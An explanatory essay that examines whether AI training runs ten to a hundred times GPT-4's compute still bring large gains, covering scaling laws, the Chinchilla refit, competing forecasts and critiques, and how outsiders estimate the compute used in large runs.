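# Do larger AI training runs still pay off? Testing continued scaling after GPT-4

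## Training runs, scaling laws and the question being tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these programs by passing enormous amounts of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the network so that it predicts the text better. From about 2020, the most dependable way to get a better model was to train a bigger one on more text with more computing power. Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that this will keep working, and that training runs ten to a hundred times the size of the one behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, will bring large gains in ability. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

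### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training determines their values. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used.

A training run's total compute can be estimated closely from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the accounting that researchers still use. To predict one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. Training therefore takes about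 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The shortcut of multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives about 5.9e23 FLOP (59 followed by 22 zeros), within a few per cent of the paper's reported 5.76e23. Outside estimates put the original GPT-4 at about 2e25 FLOP, some 35 times as much as Chinchilla. A run ten times the size of GPT-4's would therefore use about 2e26 FLOP, and one a hundred times the size about 2e27.

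Better algorithms and data let a company reach the same result with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore also use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A company that doubles its training compute and makes its methods twice as efficient has quadrupled its effective compute.

### From pretraining to use

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually followed.

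Developers measure a base model by its pretraining loss, which is its average error on text held out of training. The error on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is 0 if the model was certain of the token, 0.69 if the probability was one half, and 2.30 if it was one in ten. Pretraining loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, and the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Text is partly unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, for instance, were measured on the company's internal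 codebase and cannot be compared with losses on web pages.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. Its most important part today is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on any of this. A reasoning model is one that has learned through RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity.

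Inference compute is the computation used to run a model after training. By the accounting above, a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer therefore uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would to write the answer alone. Having more parameters also makes a model more expensive to run. In December 2024 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its large Claude 3 Opus, $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4 for the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Because of the expense of running it, a company that can afford to train a very large model may still prefer not to sell it.

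### The scaling law

Kaplan's group trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along power laws as parameters, data or compute grew. In a power law, every tenfold increase in one quantity cuts the other by the same proportion. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, though the group noted that they must do so before loss reaches zero. The group advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

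Hoffmann's group overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and varied the length of training for each size. The 2020 experiments had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the steps taken during training) for every length, which understated how well short runs could perform. When Hoffmann's group matched the schedule to each run's length, they found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as many tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task.

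The group summarised its runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss that a model with N parameters reaches after training on D tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because its training text is finite. A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together the two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that a larger run can lower.

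The constants first published for this formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 usable data points from a figure in the 2022 paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The original constants did not fit these points for two reasons. Hoffmann's group had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early, as one of the group's lead authors later confirmed. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit gives 20, which is the ratio used to train Chinchilla and about what the group's other two methods found.

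| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Reducible loss removed by 100 times the compute | 51% | 56% |

The last two rows follow from the exponents. A developer with a fixed budget C picks N and D so that 6ND = C and the sum of the two penalties is as small as possible. With this split, both penalties shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)) as the budget grows. The combined exponent αβ/(α+β) is 0.155 with the original constants and 0.178 with the refit. Ten to the power of −0.155 is 0.70, so under the original constants 70% of the reducible loss remains after a tenfold increase in compute, and 0.70 squared, or 49%, remains after a hundredfold one. The correction matters a good deal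 for how to design a run but changes the expected gain from a larger run rather little. With either set of constants, ten times the compute should remove roughly 30% of the reducible loss, and a hundred times should remove roughly half.

These percentages look much smaller on a chart of total loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a total loss of 1.92 with the original constants, of which 0.23 is reducible, and 1.97 with the refit, of which 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by 0.07 or 0.05 respectively, around 3%. The two estimates of E, the loss floor, differ by 0.12, which is more than the gain from the tenfold run. Without a reliable value for E, a reader cannot tell from a loss curve what share of the reducible loss a run removed.

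All of this assumes that the developer allocates the compute well. At 20 tokens per parameter, a tenfold run needs a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters and 26 trillion tokens, and a hundredfold run needs about 4 trillion parameters and 80 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's group trained every model on less than one full pass through its dataset, so the formula doesn't cover what happens when a developer runs out of fresh text and has to repeat data. They also saw slight curvature at their highest compute budgets, and a hundredfold run would use more than 3,000 times Chinchilla's compute.

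Companies also depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio minimises only training loss for a given training budget. A developer that expects heavy use will train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, accepting a somewhat higher loss in exchange for cheaper inference.

### Why a smooth fall in loss does not say which abilities appear

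Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most of those tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Many skills also need a long run of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete a ten-step problem about 11% of the time, and raising its accuracy to 90% per step increases that to 35%. So a modest, steady improvement in prediction can look like a sudden new ability, or go unnoticed if nobody set a test of the right difficulty.

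Lower loss does not improve performance evenly across tasks, as Chinchilla and Gopher show. The formula predicted that Chinchilla would have the lower loss, but it does not predict scores in individual subjects. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

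Developers can forecast a model's score on a single known test, within limits. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to the models trained with less compute in a family of small open models, then used it to predict how often the one trained with the most would solve grade-school maths problems. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. The result covers one benchmark, and the largest run used about 2e22 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so the factor of 100 may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a hundredfold increase in compute is at the limit of what a developer can forecast, and only for tests that already exist.

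OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at the losses where they did. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses.

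Abilities therefore need a separate measure. A single benchmark works poorly over long periods because models soon score close to the maximum, which makes them hard to distinguish. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Anthropic has an internal version, the AECI, which appears in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI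 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026; scores on the two scales are not interchangeable. Both indices measure the finished model, after post-training and with whatever inference compute the test allowed, so a rise in the score does not by itself show which stage produced it.

### GPT numbers and the question

Under OpenAI's former naming convention, raising the version number by one meant using about 100 times the training compute, and raising it by a half meant about 10 times. GPT-4.5 was therefore meant to use about 10 times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5 did not follow the convention, which would have required on the order of 1e27 FLOP for pretraining. According to Epoch estimates in Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

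By then doubts about large runs were a year old. In late 2024 Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest ones. Understanding AI compared those reports with a conflicting account from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which held that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had improved with scale as expected, but that the company had found it more useful for improving a smaller model than as a product. Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic not releasing the model.

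A training run can disappoint for several reasons. The loss may have fallen less than the scaling law predicts, or it may have fallen as predicted without bringing abilities that anyone values. Either result would count against the assumption behind the early AGI forecasts. The run may also have been smaller than its name suggested or short of good data, or the company may have released the model with little of the RL that competing models received. These problems would mostly reflect one company's circumstances in one year.

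AGI forecasters already disagree about how to interpret such results. Insiders (AI company staff and their close associates) tend to expect AGI early, while generalists (forecasters with a broad record across subjects) tend to expect it later. Do training runs ten or a hundred times the size of GPT-4's still produce large gains in ability? If one of them produces smaller gains than expected, how much should either group change its forecast date for AGI?

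## What each side expects a tenfold or hundredfold run to show

People who argue about scaling are often arguing about different claims. The loss claim is that pretraining loss will keep falling as the scaling law predicts. The ability claim is that this fall will produce useful abilities, and the value claim is that those abilities will be worth what they cost.

A single run can confirm one of these expectations and contradict another. Claude 3.5 Opus may be an example. According to SemiAnalysis, as quoted by Understanding AI, Anthropic used the unreleased model to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score its answers during RL. If that is right, the run may have earned back its cost through a cheaper model, and sales figures for Opus would not show it.

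Only the claim about loss includes a numerical prediction. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that a result could refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute. They think no result could refute the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls, because nobody who makes it says which abilities will emerge or when. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI concedes part of this. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several drawbacks of perplexity from his post, including that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Anyone who wants to test the claim about abilities has to name the tasks and the scores first.

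The phrase "diminishing returns" causes similar trouble. Returns to compute have diminished for as long as anyone has measured them, because loss follows a power law with a small exponent. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, proposes using the phrase only for results worse than the known power laws predict. A tenfold run that removes 30% of the reducible loss is on trend, so it would not count as diminishing returns under that definition, even if the improvement looks small to a user.

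### Forecasts of large gains

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), forecasts AI progress through 2027. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought raw compute would very likely grow 100-fold from GPT-4's level by the end of that year, and plausibly 1,000-fold. He expected better algorithms to make that compute another 10 to 1,000 times as effective. His best guess for the combined increase in effective compute was 100,000-fold. He estimated that effective compute had grown roughly 30,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he compared the resulting improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school student. He argued that another increase of that size could produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also expected the economic value of the models to grow tenfold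 every year or two.

A tenfold run supplies only one of those five orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold run only two. If each contributes equally, as the method assumes, a tenfold run with unchanged algorithms should produce about a fifth of the jump Aschenbrenner forecasts, so his own count implies an unspectacular result. His forecast also relies on gains he calls "unhobbling", such as RL, chain-of-thought reasoning and tool use, which he expects to turn chatbots into agents.

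Aschenbrenner expected models to solve GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two. At the time, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and experts in the relevant field about 80%. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 soon did much better on expert-level questions of this kind, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* (2025). RL and longer thinking set those models apart, so the prediction could come true without anyone testing whether larger pretraining runs pay off.

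Aschenbrenner saw a shortage of text as the main risk. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, has about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. A hundredfold run at the Chinchilla ratio needs about 80 trillion, so a developer would have to train on the web text nearly three times. That is well below the sixteen passes after which, he reports, repetition adds almost nothing. But he considers most of that text poor, and he acknowledged "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

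Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues had first measured the trends on models costing $1,000 or $10,000, and had forecast that those trends would hold for models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he gave a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He wrote that another factor of ten may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would cost at least tens of billions of dollars and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027.

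The percentages are invented, but they imply a testable pattern. On a benchmark where scores still have room to rise, each tenfold increase should add about as many points as the one before. These increases are in dollars, not FLOP, and Amodei guesses that better methods and hardware cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. If so, a tenfold larger budget spent a year later would achieve what a fortyfold larger one would today. A test of pretraining scale has to correct for those gains.

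Pachocki's forecast is the most recent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that he expects further new abilities when loss on OpenAI's own test set enters the range of 0.68 to 0.70. He also wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027. He does not know what the new abilities will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them, so no result in that range would show the forecast to be wrong. A flattening loss curve would not contradict it either, because he expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the irreducible loss.

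### Doubts about data and abilities

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, is the most often quoted critic, but his position is milder than the quotations suggest. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, a remark that the think tank Centre for Future Generations discussed in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024) reported his speech at the NeurIPS conference that December, where he said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because the supply of internet text is limited. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and was ending. He said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference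 "for sure", but he did not believe it would transform everything.

Within days he clarified that current methods will keep improving without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). He therefore doesn't predict that a hundredfold run will fail on benchmarks. He is puzzled that models do well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind. He attributes this gap to companies choosing, often unintentionally, RL tasks that resemble the tests, and to models generalising much worse than people. He compares the models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. If he is right, scores will rise faster than performance on work unlike the training tasks.

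The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised doubts about supply when BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, was the field's favourite test. He cited an estimate, from a manuscript he was contributing to, that scaling models to succeed on BIG-Bench would take more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. Such extrapolations have a mixed record. When MATH, a set of competition problems, came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5%, and its creators judged that relying on larger budgets and models alone would be impractical. According to Aschenbrenner, the best score reached 50% within about a year and later passed 90%. MATH's creators had also said that progress would probably need new algorithms, and models did get better methods as well as more compute.

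Marcus's other objection is easier to test. He says some important tasks might not improve with scale at all, such as working out what a speaker implies but does not state. He is in effect predicting uneven gains, which a larger run could refute if he lists the tasks beforehand. Yann LeCun, the neural-network pioneer who long led Meta's AI research, objects more broadly that language models of any size are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His view is compatible with almost any result short of AGI from a tenfold run.

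The computer scientist Sara Hooker asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), an essay about using training compute as a trigger for regulation. Her later *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, summarises her case as being that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss and that small models now beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

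These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, partly because parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute a training run used. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 7e23 FLOP to train, more than Chinchilla, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. The small models are also newer than the ones they beat, so their developers had better data and methods. Supporters of scaling expect newer, smaller models to beat older, larger ones. Amodei, for example, points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, outscored it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. Hooker's examples show that methods can outweigh size, but they don't show how much a larger run with the same methods would gain.

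### The argument that the law itself is a bad bargain

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the loss claim but uses it to argue against the enthusiasts. *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in 2025, starts from the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan's group measured for compute. If loss falls as the 0.05th power of compute, halving it takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times more compute, and he notes that in most fields people would hope for a noticeable improvement after a 70-fold increase in spending. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers have already paid for one halving and might manage another, but that after that it is probably "game over".

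The factor of a million is for halving total loss, which includes any part that no model could remove. The formula from Hoffmann's group separates out that part, and with either the original or the corrected exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 to 90 times the compute. Ord observes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight power law and concludes that the scaling is even worse. An irreducible floor would bend the curve of total loss in the same way, even if the reducible part kept falling as before. Because the floor is unknown, the published losses don't show which description is more informative.

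Ord's complaint about cost doesn't depend on the factor of a million, however. In Amodei's illustration, going from 20% to 40% of coding tasks costs an extra $9 million, and going from 40% to 60% costs an extra $90 million, so each percentage point becomes ten times as expensive. The two men describe much the same curve but differ over what the later points are worth. Ord leaves open whether financial returns could grow much faster than technical quality, which would still make the steep cost a good investment.

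Amodei thinks larger training runs still pay off. In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), he gave Patel a simplified example of a model that costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next model. Patel objected that a model earns such margins only while it is among the best, so the cost of its successor should be counted. Amodei accepts that training has diminishing returns. If a company spending $100 billion a year on compute raised training's share of that from 50% to 70%, the extra $20 billion would give it only 1.4 times the training compute. He thinks it might do better to spend that money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

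### Forecasts that run sizes would grow more slowly

Some forecasters expected training runs to stop growing for a while but did not expect larger runs to disappoint. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in October 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP, about fifty times GPT-4's, until 2027. To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to expand its computing capacity tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. Even a release every three years would require a fivefold expansion each year. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, attributed the pause to easier gains from reasoning and expected companies to return to pretraining once those gains ran out.

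Other forecasts had spending rising much faster. In a 2024 interview summarised by the Marketing AI Institute, Amodei guessed that a single model might cost more than $10 billion to train in 2026, and that companies would aim for $100 billion clusters by 2027. Even he expects the growth to level off eventually, since compute has been growing about threefold a year and no economy can grow that fast.

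The absence of a larger run is not evidence for or against the loss claim or the ability claim. It is weak evidence on the value claim, because it shows that companies had better uses for their chips at the time. Aschenbrenner's timetable for AGI requires a hundredfold increase in raw compute by the end of 2027, so a slower build-out would push back his forecast date even if each FLOP improved models as much as he expects.

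### Writing the test down

Wildeford's forecast for GPT-5 was specific enough to check independently, but it left open whether larger training runs still pay off. He predicted GPT-5's time horizon as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Wildeford's own forecasting model predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR found 2 hours 17 minutes, which is within that range.

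Wildeford still learned little about pretraining from GPT-5. He inferred from the speed of its responses that OpenAI had built it on a smaller base model than GPT-4.5. If so, the trend could continue whether or not larger runs paid off. He had hoped to see GPT-4.5 with reasoning added. A test of scale needs that kind of comparison, between a larger and a smaller base model with the same post-training and the same inference compute.

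The forecaster should therefore fix the run's compute, the text and tokenizer for measuring loss, the comparison model, the benchmarks, and the date for judging adoption before the result is known. The date matters because first impressions have been wrong before. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that many people dismissed GPT-3 in 2020 as a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 with only moderately better scores. A developer should also fit the loss prediction to smaller runs that use the same methods. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026), which draws on experience training models, warns that getting a better model out of more compute is less straightforward than people assume.

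The table shows what each position predicts. "Weakening returns" combines the views of Sutskever, Marcus and Hooker, not all of whom would accept every entry. "Steep costs" is Ord's view. Where they gave no figure, the entry is an inference from their arguments.

| Outcome | Continued scaling | Weakening returns | Steep costs | Does it discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss falls | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
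| Share of reducible loss removed | About 30% for a tenfold run, about half for a hundredfold run | Less, as fresh text runs short | As the law predicts | Yes, on the loss claim |
| Finished model beats its predecessor on benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Benchmark gain over the last model of equal post-training | About as large as from the previous tenfold step | Smaller, and absent on some tasks | About as large, at ten times the cost | Yes, on the ability claim |
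| Performance on work unlike the training tasks | Rises along with benchmark scores | Lags behind them | No clear prediction | Yes, on the ability claim |
| Price per token at launch | Higher | Higher | Higher | **No** |
| A smaller, newer model soon catches up | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Adoption by large firms in the first months | Slow | Slow | Slow | **No** |
| Sales at the higher price after a year | Enough to repay the run | Too few | Could go either way | Yes, on the value claim |

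The price row is based on model size. At the Chinchilla ratio, the model from a tenfold run needs about 3.2 times as much compute to generate each token, and the model from a hundredfold run needs ten times as much, so a high launch price doesn't mean the run failed. Whether customers keep paying that price is informative, unless the company uses the model mainly to train cheaper ones, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus.

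Slow early adoption is equally uninformative. Amodei told Patel that large enterprises adopt even easily installed products months later than start-ups because of legal, security and compliance checks. He forecast industry revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, and found it hard to imagine that it would not reach trillions before 2030. These predictions have dates and could prove wrong, but they concern the whole business rather than larger pretraining runs. By his figures, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Over the same years companies added RL, tools and coding products to their models, so crediting that growth to larger pretraining runs would require sales figures for individual models, which companies seldom publish.

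## How much compute the large runs used

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly established that any training run used a hundred times GPT-4's compute (2e27 FLOP). No developer has announced one, and the highest outside guesses, at about 1e27 FLOP, came to look doubtful after a statement from Anthropic on 4 December. GPT-4.5 and one or two other runs probably used ten times GPT-4's compute, but their developers have not published FLOP figures.

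Companies keep these figures from competitors, and showing confidential material to outsiders doesn't necessarily make it public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential material, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders have to estimate the size of a run from chips, prices and parameter counts.

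### Chips, days and utilisation

The usual way to estimate a run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of that speed used for the training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, or while engineers restart the cluster after a failure.

Suppose a company trains on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the largest cluster anyone had in 2024. Each H100 performs roughly 1e15 operations per second, so the cluster's rated speed is 1e20 FLOP per second. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, the run comes to:

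1e20 FLOP per second × 7.9 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

This estimate is about 15 times the compute of GPT-4. The total would be 2.4e26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.9e26 at 50%. A two-month run at 40% would use 2.1e26. An analyst who knows the cluster but has to guess the utilisation and the length of the run can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The same arithmetic supports the accepted figure of 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis's analysis of leaked data, cited by Transformer, suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100, the H100's predecessor, performs about 3e14 operations per second, so the cluster would have done about 6e25 FLOP at full speed. The accepted figure therefore implies a utilisation of about a third, which is plausible for a run of that period.

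Cost gives a rough check on compute. Assuming an H100 costs $2 an hour, the run in the example costs about $440 million. Anthropic told the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note quoted on Simon Willison's blog. At the same hourly rate, $30 million pays for about 2e25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 used.

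### Working back from the price

When a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and training token count (D), the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a better estimate of training compute (C) than any of the methods above. Developers of closed models publish neither count, so outsiders try to infer the number of parameters from what the company charges to use the model.

The analyst subtracts an assumed profit margin from the price of an output token to get the cost of generating it. Dividing that by the cost of a FLOP on the company's chips, at an assumed utilisation, gives the FLOP per token, and half of that is the number of parameters. The analyst then assumes that the company trained the model on the best number of tokens for its size, and applies the formula to estimate the training compute.

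The last step magnifies any mistake. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. An analyst who thinks a model is twice its real size will then overestimate its training compute fourfold.

Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed hardware estimates on the forum LessWrong, ran into this problem with Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed that the chips serving them ran at 60% to 70% of their rated capacity. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he calculated that a model half as large would fit the same price and margin if the chips ran at only about 30%. Estimating a model's size from its price therefore also requires knowing how heavily its chips are used.

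### Number formats, sparsity and reused models

Two training runs with the same FLOP count may not be equally large in practice, partly because they may use different number formats. Chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, as in BF16, which uses 16. The example above assumed BF16. In FP8, the same chips would do about 6e26 FLOP in the same three months. The extra operations let the company train a larger model or use more text, but each one is less exact. Estimates that don't name the format are therefore uncertain by a factor of two. That factor is growing, and Nesov puts it at 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

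Sparsity causes larger errors. A mixture-of-experts model has much of its network divided into blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Only the parameters that a token uses, called active parameters, belong in the formula. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and its base model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The active count gives 3.3e24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's compute, while using the total count would give 6e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute.

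A sparse model also needs more training tokens per active parameter than the 20 that suit an ordinary model, and outsiders disagree about how many more. For a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones, Nesov used to assume 120 tokens per active parameter and now leans towards 60. That change alone halves his estimate of the compute used to train a model of a given size.

A model's training compute is harder to define when its developer continues pretraining an existing base model instead of starting again. Nesov infers from the published loss figures that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this. He guesses, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If a company uses 1e26 FLOP to train a base model and later adds 2e25, the total for the new release is either 2e25 or 1.2e26 FLOP, depending on whether the base model's training is included.

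Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises a related difficulty. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could include the compute that went into the larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be such a case if Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus to write some of its training text. There is no agreed rule on whether to count this compute, and companies seldom say whether they do.

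### The runs up to 2025

Before 2024, probably no company had a training cluster of more than about 30,000 H100s. Four months on such a cluster gives about 1e26 FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4 used, so a run with ten times GPT-4's compute was hardly possible. Epoch AI estimates that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year over the same period, but those runs did not necessarily produce the best models.

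GPT-4.5 is the best candidate for a tenfold run. OpenAI's naming convention implies a target of about 2e26 FLOP, though the actual run may have missed it. Three months on a 2024 cluster like the one in the example would give 3e26 FLOP. Epoch expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million, but the same article also uses a round figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, those amounts correspond to between 1.4e26 and 3.6e26 FLOP. Together, these estimates put GPT-4.5 at between 7 and 18 times GPT-4's compute, or more if OpenAI trained it in FP8. The estimates share some assumptions, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

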